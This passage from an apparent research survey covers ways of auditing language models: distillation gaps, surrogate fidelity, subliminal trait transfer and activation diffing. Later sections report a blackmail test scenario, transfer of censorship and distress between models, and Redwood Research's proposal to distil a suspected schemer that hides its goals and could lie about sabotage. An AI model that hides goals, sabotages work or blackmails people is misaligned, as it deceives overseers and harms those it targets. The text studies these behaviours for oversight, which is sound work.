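The formula also predicts how well the student models text, and a student can do that well without resembling its teacher. Some students larger than their teachers outperformed them, but with enough further distillation their cross-entropy rose again toward the teacher's as they copied the weaker model more faithfully. Busbridge and colleagues separately measured the KL divergence between teacher and student, and in every comparison it grew as the teacher improved. An auditor who distils a strong model should therefore expect a larger residual even if the model has no hidden abilities.

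The same approach is more useful when an auditor applies it to individual slices. Suppose students with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters disagree with the teacher on 20%, 14% and 10% of ordinary questions, but on 60%, 59% and 58% of calendar questions. Quadrupling the student's size halves the disagreement on ordinary questions but barely reduces it on calendar questions. The calendar gap therefore needs an explanation beyond the student's size, though it might still be an ordinary one, such as a lack of calendar questions in the distillation data.

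### Where do teacher and student disagree?

The average gives an auditor little idea of where to look, so several groups have examined disagreement token by token. Busbridge and colleagues found that their small students had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident. This is somewhat encouraging because the teacher's confidence might reflect knowledge the student lacks, but it might also reflect a fixed habit, such as always formatting an equation the same way.

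Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, studied *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. At each position they calculated two numbers. The first, D, is the KL divergence between the models over the tokens that either of them considers likely. The second, C, is the total probability the teacher gives to the student's own top candidates, for example its top 16. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they split the disagreement:

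learnable disagreement = D · C

incompatible disagreement = D · (1 − C)

At a position where D is 0.8, if C is 0.9, the teacher mostly reorders tokens that already have substantial probability under the student, and the learnable part is 0.72 and the incompatible part 0.08. If C is 0.2, the teacher favors tokens that have very little probability under the student, and the learnable part is 0.16 and the incompatible part 0.64.

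To see which kind of disagreement predicts improvement, the researchers saved passages the student had written before training, then measured how far the KL divergence had fallen at the same positions afterwards. In a regression that controlled for each model's uncertainty and the position in the text, learnable disagreement had a coefficient of 0.086 to 0.087, about twice the 0.043 to 0.045 for incompatible disagreement. In follow-up tests on other maths problems and with teachers of up to 14 billion parameters, training still helped more where the teacher favoured the student's own candidates. Training on only the 5% of tokens with the most learnable disagreement often worked at least as well as training on all tokens.

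Wang and colleagues wanted to train students efficiently, so they regard incompatible disagreement as the less useful kind, but an auditor might prefer it. When disagreement is learnable, the student already has the teacher's answer among its options and only needs to weight it differently, so the disagreement doesn't suggest that a whole ability is missing. When a teacher repeatedly produces tokens that aren't among the student's options, it may be using knowledge the student lacks, or it may only be using a notation unfamiliar to the student. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

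Results on correctness are more discouraging. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into one with 1.7 billion and tested whether the average disagreement between the two models over a solution could distinguish the student's correct solutions from its wrong ones. The AUC was 0.50 and 0.49 for maths, no better than guessing, and 0.60 for code. The total disagreement over a solution worked better, but mainly because it also reflected the solution's length. Within a wrong solution, the largest disagreement could fall on an ordinary word rather than the step where the reasoning went wrong.

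An auditor who ranks individual tokens by how much the student and teacher disagree could therefore spend most of their time on differences in phrasing. The result is limited because the student had already learned to imitate this teacher and the comparison used only text the student had written. It doesn't show what would happen on problems that the teacher solves and the student never does.

### Sorting disagreements into contexts

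Single tokens may be the wrong unit of comparison, because a difference that looks like noise at one position may form a pattern when it recurs in hundreds of similar places. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) built *BehaviorBox*, a method to find such patterns without choosing the categories in advance.

The researchers used a separate language network to produce a list of 768 numbers describing each of about 80 million words in its context. They appended to each list the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave the word. They scaled up these two probabilities to make up 70% of the list's magnitude, because the next step might otherwise have failed to capture them. A sparse autoencoder then learned a dictionary of 3,000 features from the lists. The researchers kept a feature only if one model clearly did better on the words that activated the feature most strongly. A language model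 labeled each of these groups of words, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad labels.

The contexts were often very specific. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 did better than the 7-billion-parameter versions on dialect and archaic spelling (such as "wood" for "would"), bibliographies, and the double commas that separate entries in old church registers. The smaller Llama did better on some sequences of tabs in stories.

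Average scores were a poor guide to the number of such differences. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the collection much worse than the base version did, yet 17 of the 26 features that separated them favoured the chat version. Comparing Llama with OLMo at the same size produced the most features, although their average scores were almost equal.

Most of these slices came from the same words used to train the dictionary, so they still needed testing on new data. Tjuatja and Neubig ran one independent check. They had Llama 13B and OLMo 13B generate text freely, then counted eight strings that they expected one model to use more, based on the features. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant in the predicted direction. None of the models was a distilled copy of another, so it is still unknown what the method would find in a student's shortfall. But the automatic search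 did turn differences between two models into descriptions that a person can test. Those differences were mostly in spelling and punctuation, and none was something an evaluator would call a hidden ability.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, approaches the problem from the other end, starting with a list of abilities. This position paper argues that equal scores don't imply equal capabilities, because distillation reproduces only those aspects of the teacher that someone trained on or measured. For a capability c, it defines the loss as

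Δ_c = average over inputs from 𝒟_c of d_c(teacher's behavior, student's behavior)

where 𝒟_c is a set of inputs on which that capability matters and d_c measures the difference. The main score can be equal for both models while Δ_c is large. The paper's examples include knowing when not to answer, citing the right evidence and recovering from one's own errors. It cites a test for distilled code models that rewrites programs without changing what they do. That test found discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers that accuracy scores had missed.

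This gives an auditor a reason to compare models on more than benchmark scores. But an auditor can calculate Δ_c only after someone has named c and collected suitable inputs, which nobody has done for a hidden ability. An auditor using a list like Wang's can therefore find unexpected losses of known abilities, while a search like BehaviorBox might turn up a context that wasn't on the list.

### A long tail of small skills

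The last loss Wang lists is rare cases, which a student can lose with almost no effect on its average score. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, proposed in 2023, explains why small models might fall short mainly in this way. It assumes that a language model's knowledge is made up of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. In this account, models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and larger models learn more of the rarely useful ones.

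If the k-th skill is the one needed for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a model with the first n skills has an excess loss of roughly

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve researchers see when they plot a model's loss against its size. Each skill arrives all at once, but the curve is smooth because it averages over many skills.

Suppose α = 1, the teacher has the first 1,000 skills, and the student has only the first 100. The 900 missing skills matter for about 0.54% of tokens. The most common of them, number 101, matters for about 0.006%, or roughly 1% of the shortfall. A sample of a million tokens would contain about 60 that need it. Skill number 1,000 would come up 0.6 times on average, so it would more likely than not be absent from the sample. Loss curves for real language models suggest a much smaller α, which spreads the shortfall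 over even more skills.

On this account, the gap between a student and its teacher is a collection of small, rare differences, most of them harmless, with no single large cause or impressive ability for an auditor to find. The larger models' advantage on archaic spelling and church registers in BehaviorBox fits this account, but the smaller Llama's advantage on tabs does not, since a smaller model should have only a subset of the larger one's skills.

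A skill that is rare in ordinary text can still be important, though. The ability to find a flaw in encryption software might matter for one token in a billion on the web but for every token in a security audit. The account therefore gives auditors a reason to measure the shortfall on text from dangerous areas, where an otherwise rare skill would be common enough to detect. The account also assumes that skills are separate. If an ability combines many common skills, and the student has a weaker form of each, that ability would not appear as a single missing skill.

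### Which traits pass to the student?

Besides failing to learn some of what they are taught, students pick up things that nobody meant to teach them, and these leave little or no gap between student and teacher.

The best-known case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the preference and trained a student, another copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than before. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model or from models with the same initial weights.

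A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights after a little training. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. A student that starts at θ and takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

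δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. This holds even for inputs that have nothing to do with owls. With different starting weights the student has a different J, and the argument fails.

Stanton and colleagues tested shared starting weights in 2021 and found no benefit. Students that began from their teacher's initial weights agreed with it on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that began from random weights. The two findings are compatible because the calculation applies to small changes, whereas those networks had trained for a long time, and because a student can pick up one preference without becoming a closer copy overall. A student with low fidelity may therefore still have acquired a particular trait from its teacher.

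Experiments in 2026 found that some traits also pass between unrelated models. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Researchers trained a base version of Qwen on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, and this student showed more distress than a student trained on Llama's answers. Removing every answer with a sign of negative emotion did not prevent this, and a stricter filter that removed about twice as many answers made little further difference.

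Political censorship passed from teacher to student in a similar way. A Qwen model denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. A student based on Llama denied 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to prompts with almost no connection to China. Its denial rate rose by about 34 points, to about nine points below Qwen's. Because the two models then shared most of the trait, an auditor who examined only the student's shortfall would probably miss it.

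Shared starting weights can't explain these results, since the models came from different families, and nobody knows what does. The student remained just as distressed after the researchers removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or its maker, which ruled out the idea that the distress came from the student believing it was Gemma. Perhaps the answers contain some related habit that the filters don't recognise.

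Distillation doesn't transfer all of a teacher's behavior, and how much it transfers can vary between students. In a test scenario from Anthropic where a model can blackmail someone, Gemma 4 31B did so almost every time. A base version of Qwen trained on Gemma's answers did so in at most 1% of trials, while a chat version of Nvidia's Nemotron with the same teacher rose from about 5% to 26%.

### What can an auditor learn by distilling a suspect model?

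Suppose a developer suspects that a capable model has harmful goals but cannot prove it. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes training a weaker, trusted model to imitate the suspect model. If reinforcement learning created the problem, the trusted model could be the original base model, and distillation would cost far less than the reinforcement learning did. The developer can also choose what the trusted model imitates. Even though the suspect model may have learned from tasks in which it cheated, the developer can distil it on tasks where it doesn't cheat, or try to filter out the cheating. Other researchers have used the same control over data to remove dangerous knowledge from a model in a way that is harder to undo.

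Redwood Research argues that the developer gains whether or not the teacher's harmful goals transfer to the student. If they do, the student may be easier to incriminate than the teacher. If they don't, the student may be a capable and harmless replacement.

The student may be an easier target partly because it may not be a single coherent schemer, meaning a model that hides its goals and plans around its overseers. Redwood Research suggests that it might instead behave like a mixture of possible schemers, some of which use worse strategies that an auditor could catch. Questioning the student partway through training may also help. A trusted student is at first too weak to recognise subtle sabotage in the teacher's work. By the end, it may understand the sabotage well enough to repeat it and lie about it. In between, it might understand what it is copying and still answer honestly when asked.

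The student could inherit the teacher's goals and its skill at hiding them. Redwood Research itself lists several ways this could happen. The bad examples might be too subtle to filter, or harmless examples might reveal enough about the teacher for training to recreate its internal structure. Training any sufficiently capable model might also tend to produce a schemer. Filtering did little in the experiments with distress and censorship, which makes the first two more plausible. A student that seems harmless might also have lost some of the capability that made the teacher worth copying.

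How much a misaligned student reveals about its teacher depends heavily on how often an aligned teacher would produce one by accident. A reader asked Redwood Research whether this could happen and was told it seemed "pretty unlikely". Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and a misaligned teacher would produce a visibly misaligned student 30% of the time. If an aligned teacher would do so 2% of the time, seeing a misaligned student raises the auditor's estimate to about 63%. If an aligned teacher would do so 10% of the time, the estimate rises only to 25%.

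A harmless student is even weaker evidence. With the 30% and 2% figures, it lowers the suspicion from 10% to about 7%. It shouldn't count for more, because in the blackmail experiments an auditor who had tried only the Qwen student would have seen almost none of the behavior that Gemma showed nearly every time.

Nobody has measured these rates for real cases of hidden goals, but an auditor can reduce the uncertainty with a control. Nemotron chose blackmail 5% of the time before it was trained on Gemma's answers, so only the rise to 26% can count as evidence about Gemma. Even that rise could come partly from the distillation process. To find out how much, the auditor could train a second student with the same starting weights and prompts, but with answers from a trusted teacher.

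The auditor can then look for the cause by changing the data and repeating the distillation, a method Redwood Research recommends for studying models in general. In the blackmail experiments, deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the blackmail rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from a model that rarely chose blackmail reduced the rate to about 9%.

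## What has been found where rules and human concepts stop explaining a model?

When a set of rules fails to match a model, an auditor can at least see which rule gave the wrong prediction, but they can't look inside a distilled student to see why it disagrees with its teacher. Where such rules have failed, researchers have mostly found faults in the rules or in the network. The best examples of finding something new come from chess and the psychology of moral choices.

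### Growing a decision tree where it fits worst

A decision tree sorts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a label. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples as the tree grows, because every split divides the examples further. TREPAN can generate new inputs and have the network label them, so in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split.

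To choose which branch n to extend next, TREPAN calculates

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of all inputs that end up in the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The tree therefore grows where the residual is largest, but common cases come first. A branch that receives 20% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them has a priority of 0.02. A branch that receives 1% of inputs and never matches the network has a priority of 0.01, so it has to wait, and the tree may reach its size limit before its turn comes.

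The table compares the networks with TREPAN's trees and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
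| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. With at most 15 splits, TREPAN's trees captured part of what made the networks better. The networks were still 1.4 to 3 percentage points more accurate, and Craven and Shavlik did not examine what the remaining disagreements between the trees and the networks had in common.

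### An automaton and a network that correct each other

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) examined the disagreements between a network and its surrogate one at a time. The surrogate was a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads and accepts or rejects the string at the end.

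They built it with L*, a 1987 algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which they could check by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, where it fails. Nobody can test every string, so Weiss and colleagues made a second approximation of the network by dividing its possible internal states into regions and treating each region as one state of another automaton.

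The method then looks for a string that the two approximations classify differently and runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L* adds states. If the other approximation is wrong, one of its regions groups internal states that behave differently, and the method splits that region. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. But the method can miss disagreements, because the two approximations may both differ from the network in the same way.

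In one experiment, networks trained to recognise strings with balanced parentheses classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each automaton that L* proposed handled parentheses nested up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. These counterexamples reflected only an ability the researchers had trained into the network. But for one network, the second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton for that network reached only depth 2, and they found no such error.

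Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with perfect scores on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method found seven counterexamples, each within about eight seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. The network classified four of the seven correctly but wrongly accepted the other three, which had no @ sign (one was "25.net"). The automaton was a failure, with 134 states and accuracy barely better than chance on the training strings. A bad surrogate can therefore still help find real faults in a network if someone checks each disagreement.

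Weiss and colleagues could tell which side was wrong because they knew the correct rule. But any surprise they found had to be a defect, because a network can't recognise balanced parentheses better than the correct rule does. To find a hidden ability this way, researchers need a task on which a model can outperform the rules people have for it.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

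A surrogate can also hide an ability by closely matching the model on inputs that don't test that ability. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. In a transformer's attention step, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, for each position in the text. Each position then takes information from the positions whose keys best match its query. The researchers simplified this step by keeping only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.

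With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. A simplified version with eight directions did badly in some cases at depths 11 and 12. The original handled those cases, although it had never seen brackets nested more than ten deep. So an auditor who measured fidelity only on familiar patterns would have found almost no residual and missed the model's ability to generalise.

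Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. They suggest these are enough for familiar strings, but that unfamiliar ones depend on finer features that account for less of the variation. A different simplification, in which each position attends only to its single best match, did slightly better than the original model on deeply nested brackets, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A gap on new data can therefore mean that the simplified model generalises better than the original.

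The researchers repeated the test with larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code, and tried them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time (an attention step has several heads working in parallel). Agreement with the original model fell most on characters where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on these characters to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages, counting only characters the original model predicted correctly.

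This head seems to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Here a gap led to a mechanism behind a real ability, which the model uses well beyond its training data. But Friedman and colleagues could recognise this head because interpretability researchers already knew about induction heads.

### What a faithful surrogate can leave out

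High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate has captured what makes a model good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a linear formula g imitates a network f with

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where 1 means a perfect imitation. On data about medical insurance costs, a network explained 87% of the variation, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate of the network had a λ of 0.92, but it explained only 67% of the variation in the costs. Everything that made the network better than a linear model was in the 8% of its behavior that the surrogate missed.

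Part of this result is unavoidable. Fitting a linear model directly to the costs gives the best linear predictor for the training data, so a linear surrogate for the network can at most match it on that data. TREPAN's trees could beat C4.5's because tree-learning programs don't find the best possible tree, and because the network supplied extra examples. But the limit on linear surrogates doesn't explain why this one was 11 points worse than the ordinary linear model.

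Eshbaugh's second dataset shows that residuals of the same size can have opposite meanings. A network learned to predict Californian house prices using data from districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's λ was about 0.65 both for these districts and for the richest 10%. Its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the richest group, so there the surrogate failed to reproduce mistakes the network had made.

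Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether one language model can stand in for another, which matters to auditors who cannot see inside a commercial model. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletions on one model explained only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Shuffling the deletion effects at random gave about 18%, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 91%. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the deletion effects on one model explained only 17% of the variation in the other's.

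The abstract of an earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity* said that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behavior. The later version qualifies this claim because much of the agreement on predictions came from both models answering correctly. Among questions whose answer was "yes", agreement was 50% for predictions and 43% for deletions. Among those whose answer was "no", it was 41% and 43%. When both models answered correctly, agreement was only 20% to 21% for predictions, compared with 51% to 56% for deletions. An auditor could therefore find either kind of agreement to be higher, depending on which questions they chose.

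A surrogate can also be more useful for some questions than for others. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced OpenAI's GPT-4o in 82% of cases where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence with the most words in common with the question was right 63% of the time. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not predict when it would be right. Similarity between the models' internals was also a poor predictor. Their attention patterns were nearly the same, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's deletion effects.

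### Chess concepts missing from human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its network may also contain knowledge that those concepts leave out. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such knowledge and tried to teach it to grandmasters.

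They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with several it had rejected. For each position they looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

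v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality where the plan was to avoid something.) They also required most entries of v to be zero, to keep the concept simple.

A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), checks the method on concepts people had already labeled. Vectors for strategic themes passed the corresponding test on 92% of new examples. Pushing the network's activations along such a vector also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions to choose its moves.

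Many of the unlabeled vectors were probably useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another player could learn. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

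The second filter was a residual. The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then calculated

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

where u₁ to u_k are main directions from the human games, w₁ to w_k are main directions from AlphaZero's games, and the weights β and γ make each reconstruction as good as possible. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried.

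The second term matters because neither set of directions would reconstruct a meaningless vector well, so a large residual against the human games alone would prove little. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first one. Of 10,000 initial vectors, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage test. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the players what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

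| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results. The average gain is still more than twice the larger figure.

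One concept shows what the players were learning. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the plan that followed went against the usual principle of not trading a queen for less valuable pieces. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the last four.

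The test had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think this is less likely with players who always look for unusual ideas. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts, just as the student network had trained on random positions. Without that comparison, the players' gain could have come from a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays. AlphaZero was also already known to play chess better than people, so the study found unnamed parts of a known ability.

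### Removing the noise from a theory's errors

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* uses the same kind of search on people. It judges a simple theory g against the predictions f̂ of a flexible model, here a neural network, instead of against people's noisy responses. If f is the true pattern, then on average

(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

The noise variance, σ², no longer appears, and the last two terms come from the network's errors. Those errors shrink as the network gets more data, but σ² stays the same however many people take part. The comparison with the network is better once the last two terms add up to less than σ². Nobody can check this directly because f is unknown, so the researchers waited until they had enough data for the network to predict choices better than the theory.

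The data were 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid an accident. The theory gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted a penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve or if the pedestrians on that side were crossing illegally.

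The theory's largest error against the raw data came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, so the 99.4% was almost certainly a fault in the data. A researcher who started with the largest raw error would have tried to explain this result. The worst accidents of this kind will be more extreme in datasets with more dilemmas.

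The largest differences between the theory and the network were more informative. In these dilemmas, the car was heading for a person who was crossing illegally, and could swerve to hit an animal that was crossing legally. In one of them, 30% of participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the theory predicted 70%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. People seemed to follow a separate rule that humans come before animals. Another group of errors suggested a similar preference for the young over the old. The researchers added these and other terms in four rounds:

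| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six general comparisons, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With finer comparisons, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final theory was as accurate as the network and still readable. The lookup table used to estimate completeness reached 80.4%, but the researchers scored it on the data they had built it from, so the real limit is probably lower.

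The first round showed that the method could recover known structure, but it did not really discover anything new, because the designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied all six comparisons. The later rounds suggested three less obvious effects, which the researchers tested on new participants after publicly registering their predictions.

The first was that people give criminals less of the protection they give other humans. In all 18 comparisons where the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals less often than they saved other people. The second was that people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. The researchers found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight cases where they had predicted none. The third was that at crossings without a signal, if the car was heading for someone participants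 valued less, they treated that person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this effect held.

In this study the researchers had to read through the errors and notice the patterns themselves. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave that step to a language model. Participants had to choose the better of two products from the ratings of four experts, and knew how reliable each expert was. The flexible model was Centaur, trained to predict human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments. Whenever Centaur predicted a choice better than the current theory by a set margin, the program gave Qwen3-32B that case and the theory's code, and prompted it to improve the theory.

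After five rounds, the theories averaged 80.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, and the best theory scored 71.7. One of the best theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a blend of the known strategies of following the best expert alone and adding up all the ratings. Psychologists had described this kind of blend before, and Binz and colleagues did not test it in a new experiment.

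### Why some searches found more than faults

The chess study and the moral study both started from a surrogate that contained much of what people knew. Grandmasters' games cover much of chess knowledge, and the original moral theory combined values with rules, so anything these surrogates missed had a fair chance of being new. The automata of Weiss and colleagues started with almost nothing, so most of the disagreements involved abilities the researchers already knew the network had. Eshbaugh's linear formulas contained no expert knowledge of insurance or house prices, so even a close study of their residuals might have turned up only what an insurer already knew.

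Both studies also removed noise before anyone tried to interpret the residual. In the chess study, this step was a test on a student network, which removed far more candidates than the comparison with human games. But removing noise isn't enough by itself to reveal hidden abilities. Weiss and colleagues had no noise, because they checked every counterexample against the network, and they still found only defects.

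The evidence for the moral effects is stronger than the evidence from the grandmasters because the researchers predicted in advance where differences would and would not appear. A general change in how participants answered would have contradicted some of those predictions. The grandmasters only had to improve, and they could have improved for several reasons.

An auditor of a language model would have trouble finding a comparable record of human knowledge. AlphaZero learned without human examples, so the researchers could treat grandmasters' games as a separate record of what people know. Language models learn mostly from human writing. An ability could come from that writing and still be unknown to the model's evaluators, and an auditor who compared the model with human writing would then classify the ability as familiar.

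## What does comparing a model with its earlier version reveal?

An auditor who lacks a good record of human knowledge can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version is an unusually close match. It learned from much the same writing, and fine-tuning typically uses only a small fraction of the original training's computing power. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) expect fine-tuning mostly to reweight behavior the model already had.

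Using the earlier version as the surrogate also removes many ordinary causes of a gap. The surrogate needs no new training, so an unlucky seed or too few examples can't cause the gap, and it has the same capacity and form as the model. The two versions usually share their layers and vocabulary, so a researcher can subtract one from the other number by number. The residual comes from the later training, but it mixes together everything that training changed, including tone and formatting.

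Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the approach to reviewing the changes in a new version of a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest it could have caught the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

### Subtracting activations

One of the simplest methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each. For each position j they calculate

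δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned model's activation − earlier model's activation)

Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning produces even on text unrelated to its subject.

The researchers interpret this shift in two ways. First, they insert a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which tokens it predicts. Second, they *steer* the model by adding a scaled copy of δ to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

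The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others gave harmful advice or kept a word secret in a guessing game. An AI agent received the readouts, sent a limited number of prompts to both versions, and described what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the general aim (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
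|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL did better without sending a single prompt than the other agent did with 50.

### Are these models too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues regard their success as a warning. All the examples in such a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can reduce its training loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the earlier version's. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better, so the shift was at least partly overfitting.

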